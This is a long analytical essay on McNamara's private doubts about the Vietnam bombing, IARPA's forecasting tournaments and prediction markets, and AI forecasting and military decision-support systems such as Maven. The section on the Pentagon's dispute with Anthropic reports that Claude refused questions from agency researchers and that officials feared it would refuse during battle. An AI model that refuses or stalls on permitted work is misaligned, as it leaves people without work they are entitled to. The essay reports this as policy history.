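Philip Taubman, a former *New York Times* journalist, and his brother William used diaries and letters for their biography *McNamara at War* (2025). In Stanford University's *Examining Robert McNamara's double life* (2025), Philip Taubman says that McNamara vehemently advocated escalation in mid-1965 but concluded within months that the war could not be won militarily. In April 1966, McNamara told McNaughton that he badly wanted to order the troops out. Letters from Jacqueline Kennedy, President Kennedy's widow, show that he also told her he opposed the war.

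McNaughton's diary had already appeared in the conclusion of Basha i Novosejt's *"I Made Mistakes"* (2019). She argues that the gap between McNamara's public and private views was wider than historians had known. McNaughton wrote the diary at the time, so it is better evidence than the memoir McNamara published almost thirty years later. But the diary records what McNamara said to a sympathetic colleague, and his friends noticed that he argued less forcefully with Johnson.

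| Date | What McNamara said in private | What he did officially |
|---|---|---|
| June 1966 | Told Johnson that what they were doing in Vietnam scared him | Accepted the oil raids at a meeting of the National Security Council |
| October 1966 | Reported to Johnson that pacification had gone backward and the bombing had done no better | Spoke glowingly of operations in Vietnam |
| February 1967 | Condemned the bombing to colleagues with tears in his eyes | Supported Johnson's decision to expand the targets for a time |
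| November 1967 | Advised Johnson to stop the bombing | Briefed Johnson's outside advisers without disclosing this advice |

Johnson himself heard the private view in three of these four cases. McNamara's silence elsewhere mattered because Congress and many other officials could not tell that he had lost faith in the war he was running.

### From May to November 1967

On 19 May 1967 McNamara sent Johnson a long draft memorandum that he and McNaughton had written in response to Westmoreland's request for 200,000 more troops. Peter Osnos, who edited McNamara's memoir, calls it McNamara's first written break with the President in *McNamara in 67 Harrassed Puzzled*. In the memorandum, printed in *Foreign Relations, 1964-1968, Volume V*, McNamara and McNaughton wrote that there appeared to be no attractive course of action, and that Hanoi had probably decided not to negotiate until after the American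 election of November 1968. McNamara wanted to reduce the importance of South Vietnam in official statements and accept a political role for the Viet Cong. Walt Rostow, Johnson's national security adviser, told the President that the memorandum was a reaction against the Joint Chiefs and went a bit too far.

In his June memorandum McNamara compared three options for the air war, all with about the same number of sorties:

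| Option | Supporters |
|---|---|
| Mine the ports and attack transport close to Hanoi and Haiphong | Joint Chiefs |
| Concentrate on the routes south of the 20th parallel | McNamara, his deputy and the Secretary of the Navy |
| Continue the current programme with some changes | Secretary of the Air Force |

The CIA judged that none of the options would weaken Hanoi's determination or reduce supplies enough to affect the war in the South. McNamara himself doubted that his preferred option would meaningfully limit infiltration, but he recommended it because the fewest pilots would die and it would fit better with attempts to negotiate. Nearly a year after the first JASON study, which had convinced him, he was still proposing to bomb a different area as often as before.

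At Senate hearings in August, supporters of heavier bombing attacked McNamara for restraining the Air Force. He told them that bombing offered no easy way to win the war. By September he was urging Johnson to stop the bombing indefinitely without waiting for a concession. He hoped this would help a secret approach to Hanoi through Henry Kissinger, then a Harvard professor, and two Frenchmen. One of the Frenchmen was an old friend of the North Vietnamese leader Ho Chi Minh. One of the two complained that every time he carried a message, American aircraft bombed the centre of a North Vietnamese city. The attempt collapsed in mid-October.

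On 1 November McNamara wrote to Johnson again. He estimated that the likely escalations over the next fifteen months would kill between 10,900 and 15,000 Americans, and recommended holding the force at its existing size, handing more of the fighting to the South Vietnamese and stopping the bombing. He said in his covering note that he had not shown the paper to Rusk, Rostow or General Wheeler, because it might conflict with Johnson's views.

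At about the same time, Johnson had McNamara brief the Wise Men, a group of senior former officials, without telling them what he had just recommended. They advised that the bombing was still a useful bargaining chip. On 29 November Johnson announced that McNamara would leave to run the World Bank. McNamara later said he had never heard back about the memorandum, but Johnson did consider it. An archive record at Georgetown University describes a memorandum for the file of 18 December in which Johnson recorded his decisions on the questions McNamara had raised. He decided against a unilateral bombing halt.

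### Why the bombing continued

Some of Johnson's advisers did not believe the critical studies. The Joint Chiefs and the command in Saigon still said in 1969 that the bombing had succeeded, after the CIA, the State Department and the Pentagon's civilians had judged it a failure. Disbelief is a less convincing explanation for Johnson's own delay in stopping the bombing. In March 1965, when the campaign was only weeks old, he said he could not see any way of winning but nothing would be as bad as losing. A President who thought this could accept the studies' findings and still keep bombing.

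Out of loyalty, McNamara kept his doubts from people who might have acted on them. Taubman says McNamara could never bring himself to tell Johnson to quit Vietnam, and later told an interviewer that there was no higher loyalty in Washington than to the President. Basha i Novosejt adds that McNamara thought the White House and the State Department should set strategy, while his own job was to supply the forces for it. He also stayed in office because he believed a Northern victory would spread Communist influence in Asia and feared that his resignation would encourage Hanoi. If he had briefed the Wise Men candidly in November, some of them might have changed their minds before the Tet offensive. But his loyalty cannot explain why Johnson rejected advice that McNamara had given him in writing.

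Domestic politics affected how Johnson received that advice. McNamara was a close friend of Robert Kennedy, whom Johnson feared as a rival, and in March 1967 McNamara helped with a Kennedy statement calling for a bombing halt. When McNamara recommended a halt six months later, Johnson had reason to suspect that the advice was a political manoeuvre as well as an honest judgement. Johnson was also under pressure from senators who wanted heavier bombing. Better numbers from McNamara could have done little to reduce that suspicion or pressure.

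Johnson's advisers used the hope of negotiation to argue both for and against the bombing. McNamara saw it as a reason to stop, because raids kept disrupting the secret contacts. The Wise Men wanted to keep bombing so that the United States would have something to give up in return for a concession. Rostow wrote in May 1967, in *Memorandum From the President's Special Assistant (Rostow) to President Johnson*, that the United States obviously could not stop unconditionally while the enemy was attacking across the border zone. Each side could cite the lack of progress as support for its own view.

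The disagreement over aims was the hardest to resolve with analysis. McNamara described the American commitment narrowly, as stopping or offsetting Northern intervention so that the South Vietnamese could decide their own future. The Joint Chiefs protested that this changed the objective and removed much of the reason for what the United States had done over the previous two years. McNaughton had been blunter in March 1965, when he assigned 70 per cent of the American purpose to avoiding a humiliating defeat and only 10 per cent to giving the South Vietnamese a better life. If stopping the bombing would look like a defeat, proof that supplies were getting through was no reason to stop. In 1967 Rostow even denied that the bombing's supporters had ever expected it to stop infiltration. He still claimed that the burden on the North might bring forward a decision to end the war. Evidence could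 test that claim, but it would take years to prove him wrong.

By March 1968 the Tet offensive, the gold crisis and the New Hampshire primary had made continuing the policy look worse to Johnson than changing it. On 31 March he announced that he was stopping the bombing of most of the North. Attacks continued south of the 20th parallel, where McNamara had proposed nine months earlier to concentrate them. Johnson stopped the remaining bombing of the North on 1 November 1968, about 26 months after the first JASON study and four days before the election that chose his successor.

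## Forecasting tournaments and prediction markets in American intelligence

McNamara and Rostow disagreed about the bombing for so long partly because neither had to put a probability and a date on what it would achieve. American intelligence analysts long worked in much the same way, forecasting in phrases such as "likely" or "a fair chance". The intelligence agencies did not systematically check how accurate these forecasts were, as Friedman and Zeckhauser pointed out in *Why Assessing Estimative Accuracy is Feasible and Desirable*. Many people in the agencies resisted such checks and preferred to judge an analysis by critical review, according to Lehner, Michelson and Adelman in *Measuring the Forecast Accuracy of Intelligence Products*.

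Starting in 2010, the intelligence agencies' research arm, the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), paid for two experiments that scored forecasts against events. Officials could see how well the new methods worked before deciding whether to use them. Nobody had been able to test Enthoven's case against attrition in this way.

### A market and a tournament

IARPA and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence opened a prediction market on the intelligence agencies' classified network in 2010. In a prediction market, people trade contracts that pay out if an event happens. Suppose a contract pays $1 if North Korea tests a nuclear weapon by a certain date. If it sells for 60 cents, the traders as a group put the chance at about 60 per cent. This market used points instead of money, to avoid conflicts of interest, and drew about 190,000 forecasts from 4,300 people.

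In 2011 IARPA also began a forecasting tournament as part of a programme called Aggregative Contingent Estimation. It chose five university and industry teams, as Good Authority's *Does anyone make accurate geopolitical predictions* recounts. The forecasters came from the general public and had no access to secrets. They stated the probability of each event and their team combined the answers, a method researchers call a prediction poll.

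IARPA ranked the results by the Brier score, which for a yes-or-no question is the squared error of the forecast:

Brier score = (probability − outcome)²

The outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not, so a lower score is better.

| Forecast | Score if it happens | Score if it does not |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 70% | 0.09 | 0.49 |
| 90% | 0.01 | 0.81 |

Suppose a forecaster privately thinks an event is 70 per cent likely. If she reports 70 per cent, her expected score is 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49, or 0.21. If she exaggerates to 90 per cent, it worsens to 0.25, the same as if she had reported 50 per cent. She therefore does best by reporting what she thinks.

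IARPA scored the current forecast each day a question was open and averaged the daily scores, which rewarded people for being right early. It also added the squared errors for "yes" and "no", so its scores are twice those in the table.

### How the Good Judgment Project won

The winning team was the Good Judgment Project, led by the psychologists Barbara Mellers and Philip Tetlock. It trained forecasters to resist common biases and to start from base rates. To estimate how likely a particular president is to fall to a coup, for example, a forecaster would first look up how often presidents in similar countries have. The project also found that people forecast better in teams. Pharmacy Times' *Teams better than individuals at intelligence analysis, research finds* reports that participants did better if they kept up with the news and treated forecasting as a skill that needed practice.

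The project then picked out its most accurate forecasters, whom it called superforecasters, and gave their answers more weight. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* summarises a 2015 paper by Mellers and her colleagues, which found that superforecasters could tell which events would happen 300 days ahead as reliably as ordinary forecasters could 60 days ahead. Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues (2019) also attribute part of the project's success to response scales that had more gradations than the few verbal categories analysts use.

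The last ingredient was a statistical adjustment that moved the combined forecast further from 50 per cent. If each forecaster knows something the others do not, their evidence together is stronger than any one person's and justifies a more confident forecast. The project's statisticians therefore averaged the forecasters' log-odds, the logarithm of p/(1 − p), where p is the probability, and multiplied the average by a number greater than one. For example, if three people put an event at 60, 70 and 80 per cent, averaging their log-odds gives a combined forecast of about 71 per cent. Doubling that average raises the forecast to 85 per cent.

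The project's supporters say it was 35 to 72 per cent more accurate than the four other teams.

### The claim about classified information

*Comparing top forecasters and domain experts* describes the better-known claim, that superforecasters beat intelligence analysts with access to secrets by 30 per cent, as a common misconception. The claim comes from a study by Seth Goldstein, who managed the programme at IARPA, and his colleagues. They compared the project's best method of combining forecasts with the classified prediction market on 139 questions. The project's average score was 0.15 and the market's was 0.23, a difference of about 35 per cent (lower scores are better). On IARPA's doubled scale, these scores are equivalent to always giving the outcome that occurred a probability of 73 per cent and 66 per cent respectively.

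The margin is real, but popular accounts misdescribe both groups. The project's figure came from its wider pool of poll forecasters, only a fraction of whom were superforecasters. The intelligence staff were trading points on a website, which was not how they produced assessments for the President. The project also used an algorithm to combine its forecasts, while the agencies relied on a market price. To find out whether the volunteers were the better forecasters, IARPA would have had to poll the intelligence staff and put their answers through the same algorithm. The result is still awkward for the agencies, because whatever secrets the traders knew did not make up for the weaker method.

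Researchers also compared the classified market with the agencies' written reports. They turned 99 forecasts from 41 well-regarded reports into questions for the market. Since the reports gave no numbers, five experienced analysts estimated the probability each forecast implied. On average, the market put the probability of what actually happened at 70 per cent, compared with 58 per cent for the five analysts' estimates. The market could draw on later news, but it stayed ahead even when the analysts took current events into account.

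A critic who reanalysed the data found that the readers' own forecasts, written before they opened each report, were about as accurate as the market's. This is a serious weakness, because the readers may have been bad at guessing what the reports meant. Even then, the reports would be partly to blame. On 22 of the 83 questions that at least two readers answered, their estimates of the probability implied by the same report differed by 50 percentage points or more. A minister could misread such a report just as widely.

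There is fairly good evidence that crowd methods can beat a prediction market whose traders are intelligence staff, but much weaker evidence that they beat finished intelligence reports.

### Ten to twenty citations in ten years

The forecasts hardly ever reached a finished report. *Obstacles to Harnessing Analytic Innovations in Foreign Policy Analysis* (Resnick Samotin, Friedman and Horowitz, 2022) draws on interviews with 25 national security professionals with first-hand experience or knowledge of these projects. One estimated that 10 to 20 finished assessments had cited the classified market in all the time it ran. None of the interviewees knew of any attempt to include prediction poll results in a report, although the agencies did circulate the Good Judgment Project's training material.

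No agency took lasting responsibility for the market. The National Intelligence Council, which produces assessments on behalf of all the agencies, took it over and then handed it back to IARPA. IARPA's leaders decided that their job was to develop new methods rather than run them permanently, and the funding ran out in 2020.

Resnick Samotin and colleagues sorted the interviewees' explanations into five groups, and an answer could count towards more than one:

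| Obstacle | Share of interviewees |
|---|---|
| Bureaucratic politics, including analysts' incentives | 60% |
| Decision-makers' lack of interest in probabilities | 56% |
| Doubt or ignorance about the methods' accuracy | 48% |
| Difficulty of use | 8% |
| Lack of transparency | 8% |

Analysts had little to gain from citing the prediction market and perhaps something to lose. The market gave a junior person's forecast the same standing as a senior expert's, and it kept a record of who had been wrong. Some analysts had never heard that its forecasts were any good, and one said he had thought it was a pastime for bored colleagues "who did not have an actual job."

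The market's prices were also hard to use in written assessments, in which analysts have to set out their sources and reasoning. A price of 60 cents comes with neither, and one interviewee said that the agencies' documentation rules made it difficult to cite. The same person said that readers struggled to interpret a probability without knowing the logic behind it.

Most of those who complained of a lack of interest thought one powerful sponsor could fix it, because analysts would start supplying the crowd's forecast if a senior official asked to see it. RAF Coastal Command's scientists had such a sponsor in their commander, whereas the forecasters worked for a research agency and no decision-maker had asked for their forecasts.

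These percentages are a rough guide at best, because the sample was small and the researchers found participants through their own contacts. The main question may also have skewed the answers. It asked how to get new forecasting schemes past the research stage, which encourages answers about sponsors and budgets and leaves less room for the view that the schemes deserved to end there.

### The case for leaving the forecasts out

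Some interviewees thought the numbers were of little use. One argued that most major foreign-policy choices do not depend on whether the chance of something is 20 or 40 per cent, and she was often right. Suppose evacuating an embassy costs $10 million, and failing to evacuate before an attack would cost the equivalent of $200 million. The ambassador should evacuate if the chance of an attack is above 5 per cent, so forecasts of 20 and 40 per cent lead to the same decision. A forecast that rose from 3 to 8 per cent would change the decision.

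A tournament also needs questions whose answers will be known by a set date. To score an analyst's warning that a country faces a growing risk of widespread violence, the organisers have to ask something narrower, such as whether fighting between two named groups will kill at least 100 people in a week before 1 January. The answer may be no even if the country is collapsing in some other way. *Collaborative Intelligence*, a proposal to revive crowd forecasting in the agencies, concedes that IARPA's tournaments concentrated on accuracy, with many questions in rapid succession over a fairly short period.

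Leaders mostly want to know what will happen if they act. In March 1968 Clark Clifford had to judge whether sending 206,000 more troops would change the course of the Vietnam War. A crowd could have forecast the number of attacks in April very accurately without helping him much. If the President refused the troops, no one could observe what they would have achieved.

The comparison of the market with written reports also offers some support for traditional analysis. In 37 cases, a reader moved his forecast in the opposite direction to the report's after reading it, and in 32 of those his forecast became more accurate. Presumably the report's explanation of what was driving events taught him something that its conclusion did not reflect.

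All this is a good reason to keep written analysis, but it doesn't justify ignoring the crowd altogether. An analyst could have included the market's figure in a text box and explained why she disagreed with it. Sixty per cent of the interviewees favoured requiring something like this, though others feared that analysts would treat it as a formality. The British government went further with an internal forecasting site called Cosmic Bazaar. Arc Digital's *Superforecasters in the Cosmic Bazaar* reports that civil servants, intelligence professionals, diplomats and academics used the site to forecast geopolitical events anonymously.

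### AI forecasters catch up

Until recently AI systems were clearly worse than the best people at this kind of question. The forecasting platform Metaculus ran quarterly contests between bots and professional forecasters, and the professionals led in all four from the third quarter of 2024 to the second quarter of 2025. *AI forecasting in 2026* shows their lead growing from 11 points to 20 over that period, although the smallest lead, in late 2024, could have been due to chance. Metaculus (2026) reported in February that its professionals were still ahead, and projected that AI would pass them by mid-2027.

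That July the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters on its benchmark. The best system, from the company Cassi AI, breaks each question into smaller ones, searches for recent information, and combines the forecasts of several language models. "Indistinguishable" means that the data could not rule out equal accuracy, which is weaker than showing it. The institute had last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024, so it had to extrapolate from them.

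Good Judgment, the company that grew out of the tournament team, sells human forecasts and had an obvious interest in disputing this, but its objections in *Not So Fast* are still reasonable. The 2024 superforecasters had worked largely alone and seldom updated their forecasts, whereas teamwork and updating are central to their method. The AI systems could also see market prices on some questions, and an earlier model's forecasts had correlated with those prices at 0.994. Dominus (2026), in *The copier line*, checked the benchmark's results in August and found that no entrant, human or machine, had reliably beaten the price it was shown, though Cassi's system and the superforecasters came closest. On those questions, the benchmark therefore cannot easily distinguish forecasting skill from copying the market price.

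On 5 September 2026 an AI won the seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time, against hundreds of entrants. AI systems also came second and fifth. The winner's developer, Jeffrey Liang, said he spent less than 150 hours and a couple of thousand dollars on it. He beat four startups that had raised more than $15 million between them, including Mantic, a London company that finished second. In CNA's *AI startup Mantic raises $25 million for superhuman forecasting* (2026), Mantic's founder said the company gave the eventual winner of Colombia's presidential election a 40 per cent chance early on, when the consensus was about 30. On the simple Brier score, where lower is better, Mantic's forecast scores 0.36 and the consensus 0.49. This is a useful gain, although Mantic's forecast still made him more likely to lose than win.

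The cup's human entrants were not necessarily the world's best, and its questions covered only about four months. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), by a forecaster who works with another of the startups, compares such results to exhibition matches. He nevertheless thinks AI is now close to skilled human forecasters, the opposite of what he believed a year earlier. That seems fair for short questions with clear answers, but there is much less evidence for it on questions about what a policy would cause. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that in the Forecasting Research Institute's tests about a year before, AI did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones.

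### Who is using them

AI removes some of the practical obstacles that the classified market faced. Hindustan Times reports that a forecast from superforecasters costs more than $10,000 and takes a week, while one startup charges a few dollars and takes ten minutes. An AI forecaster can also give written reasons, which a market price does not provide. But only 8 per cent of the interviewees had blamed difficulty of use, and an AI forecaster would still need someone to sponsor it.

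Hedge funds have been the quickest buyers because they can profit from a good forecast almost immediately. The evidence of government use comes mainly from the sellers. One of Mantic's investors told CNA that companies and government agencies had shown interest and that some had already integrated its AI, but Mantic would not name its customers. Hürriyet Daily News' *Startups are betting on AI to predict the future* reports that Mantic has worked for the British government but doesn't describe the work. Neither account names a decision that a forecast changed.

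American intelligence has moved faster in using AI to write reports. In April 2026, Semafor's *CIA creates first intelligence report written without humans* reported that the CIA's deputy director, Michael Ellis, expected "AI co-workers" in all the agency's analytic platforms within two years. An AI-written report can become part of finished intelligence, which the prediction market barely affected, but its forecasts may be as vague, and as seldom scored, as those that people write. The review process has not sped up to match. According to The Cipher Brief's *AI Is Speeding Up Intelligence, But Not the System Around It*, an analyst may get a machine's findings in seconds and then wait hours or days for coordination with other agencies, validation of sources, or approval to publish.

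## AI decision support in the American military

Human approval takes much less time when the American armed forces choose targets to strike than it does for intelligence reports. The armed forces use decision-support systems, software that gives a person information or recommendations and leaves the decision to them. The best known is the Maven Smart System, which the American company Palantir supplies.

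### From sensor to commander

The Pentagon started Project Maven in 2017 because its sensors were collecting far more data than its analysts could review. *Preserving Decision Sovereignty in Military AI* (Wei and Shu, 2026) describes how military AI then grew from programs that recognised objects in images into systems that combine many kinds of data and help with targeting and planning. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (Drinkall, 2025) lists a May 2024 contract that expanded Maven's use across the combatant commands, the headquarters that run American operations. NATO's operational command also uses the system. Poland signed a five-year deal for it on 27 November 2026, estimated at $300 million, according to Banner and Backbone's *This Week in Palantalk*.

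Suppose a drone films a vehicle half hidden under trees. Image-recognition software marks it as a possible missile launcher. The decision-support system puts the detection on a map with other information about the place, such as radar tracks and earlier reports, and adds it to a list of possible targets. An officer checks the evidence and passes the target to a commander, who approves or rejects the attack.

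Some military software only helps people see what is happening, but Drinkall puts Maven among the systems that also suggest what to do. A commander can reject every item on a list of targets, but the order of the list affects what he looks at first, and he may never consider a target the software missed.

### Twenty people instead of two thousand

The most quoted measure of Maven's value comes from the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps. In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) cite a study by Emelia Probasco of Georgetown University, which found that about 20 people in the corps, using Maven, matched the performance of a targeting cell from the 2003 invasion of Iraq that had needed more than 2,000. Kahn and colleagues also write that the corps cut the time needed for accurate targeting by a factor of 100. This may be the saving in staff misdescribed as a saving in time,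 since 2,000 divided by 20 is also 100.

A hundredfold reduction in staff is impressive even if the true figure is several times smaller. Some of it probably came from two decades of better communications and computers, and the count of people in the cell excludes the engineers who build and maintain the software. The comparison also doesn't measure whether the targets were worth attacking. Similarly, RAF Bomber Command's scientists could measure how accurately it bombed but not whether it was bombing the right targets.

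In the 2026 war against Iran, US Central Command reportedly used Maven extensively. Kahn and colleagues, relying on a Bloomberg report from March, write that senior commanders received information in minutes that used to take hours or days. They consider such systems a key part of how the United States attacked thousands of targets in a short period.

This speed could leave little time for checking. If a headquarters approves 500 targets a day, one officer working around the clock would have less than three minutes for each. Ten officers dividing the work would have almost half an hour per target. The software produces the list, but commanders decide how many people check it and how sure they must be. Kahn and colleagues make a similar point about Lavender, a system that Israel used to identify suspected fighters in Gaza. They think early reports that its operators had only seconds to review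 a target were probably wrong, and that its use reflected the level of confidence Israeli commanders had chosen to accept.

### Language models on military networks

The Pentagon began using Anthropic's language model, Claude, in military operations in 2024, according to a court order printed in The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026). Late that year, Anthropic and Palantir agreed to offer Claude to American intelligence and defence agencies. In July 2025, Anthropic signed an agreement with the Pentagon worth up to $200 million. OpenAI, Google and xAI also won contracts that summer.

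*Architecture of an AI-Based Automated Course of Action Generation System* (Park, Shim and Kim, 2026) cites reports that Claude helped analyse intelligence and rank potential targets inside Maven. *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*, an article in the Romanian newspaper Adevărul that cites Al Jazeera, says American forces reportedly used Claude in the January 2026 operation that captured Venezuelan leader Nicolás Maduro.

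Staff also use language models for ordinary office work through GenAI.mil, an unclassified platform. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reports contrasting accounts of it from two officials. One refused to see any work that the team had not run through AI at least once. Supporters of the intelligence agencies' prediction market had wanted an order like that from a superior but never got one. The other official paid for Claude privately and could do in 20 minutes at home what took four hours on government systems. This official blamed the government's systems, which did not let users build agents (programs that carry out tasks on their own) or connect a model to their inbox.

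### The break with Anthropic

Anthropic did not allow the Pentagon to use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon wanted to use it for "all lawful purposes", according to Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026). In February 2026 Anthropic rejected a demand from Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth to drop the two limits.

In response, the government did much more than end a contract. On 27 February and 3 March, President Trump and Hegseth declared Anthropic a supply chain risk to national security and ordered all federal agencies to stop using its products. They also banned defence contractors from doing any business with it, even on work unrelated to the military. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) lists these measures and calls the record the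 government submitted to justify them "slim".

Anthropic sued in two courts, because Hegseth had acted under two different laws:

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 8 April | The federal appeals court in Washington (the D.C. Circuit) refuses to suspend one designation while it hears the case |
| 27 August | The California court strikes down the other designation |
| 10 September | The Pentagon says it has moved about 90 per cent of its classified work off Claude |
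| 25 September | The D.C. Circuit upholds the designation before it, by two votes to one |
| 13 October | Anthropic asks the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case |
| 18 November | The government asks the court to refuse |

The two courts disagreed about Hegseth's motives. The California judge, Rita Lin, found that the government had wanted to make a public example of Anthropic and had violated its right to free speech. The D.C. Circuit concluded that Hegseth had acted because Anthropic refused a contract term, and that the company's public statements about AI safety had nothing to do with the decision. Both rulings can stand because they apply different laws. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* explains that the law in the California case concerns sabotage by an adversary, while the one in the D.C. case covers "any person".

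Foretek (2026) reports in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* that the government believes Anthropic's case raises no legal question broad enough for the full court. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) still expects a rehearing, because the full court has reversed panel rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

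The administration has not been united either. In September a senior Pentagon official reaffirmed the ban on Anthropic after comments by Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. *Top Pentagon official reaffirms Anthropic blacklist despite Lutnick comments* (Curi, 2026) described the administration as not entirely aligned on the company. On 20 November, the day after Anthropic's shares began trading, Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, said on television that the company was "definitely" still a supply chain risk.

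### Accurate advice from a distrusted supplier

The Pentagon was concerned that Claude might not answer, and the dispute had little to do with the quality of its answers. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) summarises the evidence that persuaded the D.C. Circuit. Claude had refused to answer questions from researchers at one agency, and Anthropic had said that a possible operation would break its terms of use. The Pentagon argued that people could die if the model refused to cooperate during a battle, and the court found the concern reasonable.

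The evidence for this danger was thin. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) notes that Anthropic later resolved the refusals, and that the government dropped its claim that the company could manipulate the military version of Claude after delivery. But even a small chance of losing a system during an operation would worry a commander, and the system's past accuracy could not rule that out.

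Michael's own complaint was broader. In Freedom Bunker's *"Definitely" A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), a repost of coverage of his television interview, he says that Anthropic's terms barred battlefield management and weapons development. That is hard to reconcile with reports of Claude's work inside Maven. The Pentagon evidently distrusted Anthropic less when it badly needed the company's models. According to CNBC, which the same page cites, it kept using them to support operations in Iran after talks collapsed. In May, Michael called Mythos, an Anthropic model good at finding security flaws in software, "a separate national security moment" that the whole government was handling.

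The Pentagon still faced restrictions after it changed supplier. OpenAI's contracts with the Pentagon rule out mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons and "high-stakes automated decisions", according to Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The first two limits are close to those Anthropic would not give up, so either the exact wording mattered a great deal or the dispute was partly about which side would give way.

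The Pentagon replaced Claude fairly quickly, moving most of the classified work by 10 September, about six months after the designation. Michael said that Maven had switched months earlier. Defending his own decision, he also said that users preferred newer versions of ChatGPT and found xAI's Grok much faster. He called relying on a single model a mistake, because the leading company changes so often.

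Wei and Shu recommend much the same remedy. A supplier can influence military decisions by writing limits into a model, updating it at an awkward time or threatening to withdraw it. They therefore want the state to own the software that assigns tasks, records what each model did and requires human approval. The state could then replace one company's model with another's. This would help if a supplier suddenly withdrew its model, but it would help less if one company's model were far better than the rest, because every replacement would give worse advice.

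Poland's defence minister answered the same worry by promising that the servers and data would stay with the Polish armed forces. Banner and Backbone replies that this settles where the data is kept, but not who updates the software or what Poland could do if it wanted to leave after three years.

Governments have previously tolerated advisers who could quit, such as Blackett. Blackett could not have taken the Navy's convoy plots with him, but the Pentagon was dealing with a private company whose product was already part of its targeting system.

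### Choosing targets and choosing wars

Maven helps a commander attack more targets sooner, but it does not show whether a President should go to war with Iran, what would persuade the Iranian government to make concessions, or when to end the war. During the Vietnam War, the Igloo White sensors gave American bombers plenty of targets in Laos but did not settle whether bombing could win the war.

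The military is starting to use language models for somewhat larger questions. In March 2025 it chose a team that included Scale AI, Anduril and Microsoft to build Thunderforge, a system that drafts operational plans and orders and tests them in simulated wargames. The first users were to be the American commands for Europe and the Indo-Pacific. The plans cover whole theatres of war but are still limited to how to fight.

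In *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, Elbaum and Panter (2025) call political and strategic questions the next frontier and say companies are already developing tools to help senior officials think through scenarios. They imagine a staff officer at the European command giving a model recent data on Russian troop movements and asking how to deter an attack. The answer would depend on what Russian leaders wanted and how they would interpret an American move, neither of which appears in those data.

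Public evidence about the quality of such advice is scarce. Park and colleagues say that, because of secrecy, few tests have been published even of systems that draft military plans. The published accounts of Maven and Claude describe help with targets and intelligence, and none reports that a model's advice changed a decision to start, widen or end a war. AI systems now forecast many short-term events about as well as skilled people, but they have done worse at predicting what would follow from a particular choice. Researchers have had to rely on simulations to study strategic advice, and on experiments with much simpler tasks to study how officers react to machine advice.

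### The cadets and the aircraft

An officer can err by following a machine's advice when he or she could have seen it was wrong (automation bias), or by rejecting advice that is right (algorithm aversion). Kahn and colleagues give the cruiser USS *Vincennes* as an example of algorithm aversion. In 1988 its combat system correctly identified an approaching aircraft as a civilian airliner, but the crew did not believe the identification and shot the aircraft down.

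Kahn and colleagues measured both errors by surveying 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, in May 2025. They compared the cadets with 702 members of the public from nine countries, all aged 25 or under with some university education, who had taken the same test in 2022.

Each person had to decide whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile from the taper of its wings and the shape of its wing tips and tail. After five practice rounds, they saw ten more aircraft for 7 or 10 seconds each. They gave a first answer, received advice in most rounds from what they were told was either an AI or a human analyst, and could then change their answer. The researchers randomly varied whether the advice was right and whether they described the adviser as thoroughly tested or still in training.

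The main results come from the easier rounds, in which a careful person could check the AI's advice against the picture:

| | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Easier trials with AI advice | 516 | 1,592 |
| Switched to the AI's wrong answer | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| Did not switch when the AI was right | 44.4% | 45.1% |

The percentages are shares of all the trials in the first row, including trials where the error was impossible. Kahn and colleagues also looked only at trials with wrong advice and adjusted for differences such as age and skill. They estimated that cadets followed the wrong advice 8.3 per cent of the time and the public 18.2 per cent. The gap is about the same, but both rates are roughly double the first figures.

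The figures for algorithm aversion are much harder to interpret. If the AI was right in about half of the cadets' 516 trials, the 44.4 per cent of all trials counted as aversion would be nearly nine-tenths of the trials with correct advice. The cadets had identified 77 per cent of the practice aircraft correctly, so it is hard to believe that they were wrong and rejected help that often. The count seems to include cadets whose first answer was already right. Kahn and colleagues also warn that their measure cannot separate distrust of the machine from confidence in one's own answer. The figures therefore do not establish that officers reject nearly half of the good advice they get.

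The lower rate of automation bias among cadets is better evidence, but it may not be due to military training. The public identified only 52 per cent of the practice aircraft correctly, hardly better than a coin toss, and people who are guessing have good reason to take advice. The gap remained after the researchers adjusted for practice scores. They could not adjust as easily for the three years between the surveys, when ChatGPT made AI familiar to many more people. They argue that the aircraft task had not changed and that most people still knew little about AI. But someone who had seen a chatbot make things up might well have become more careful by 2025. The cadets were also all at an American academy, and 72 per cent were men, compared with 43 per cent of the public sample.

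One result avoids the problem of the different years because it compares cadets with other cadets. They changed their answers in 8.5 per cent of trials when told that the adviser had been thoroughly tested, and in 4.6 per cent when told that it was still in training. Whether the adviser was an AI or a human made almost no difference. The effect of testing is encouraging for anyone offering a well-tested system, although the cadets were responding to a statement about testing and not to more accurate advice.

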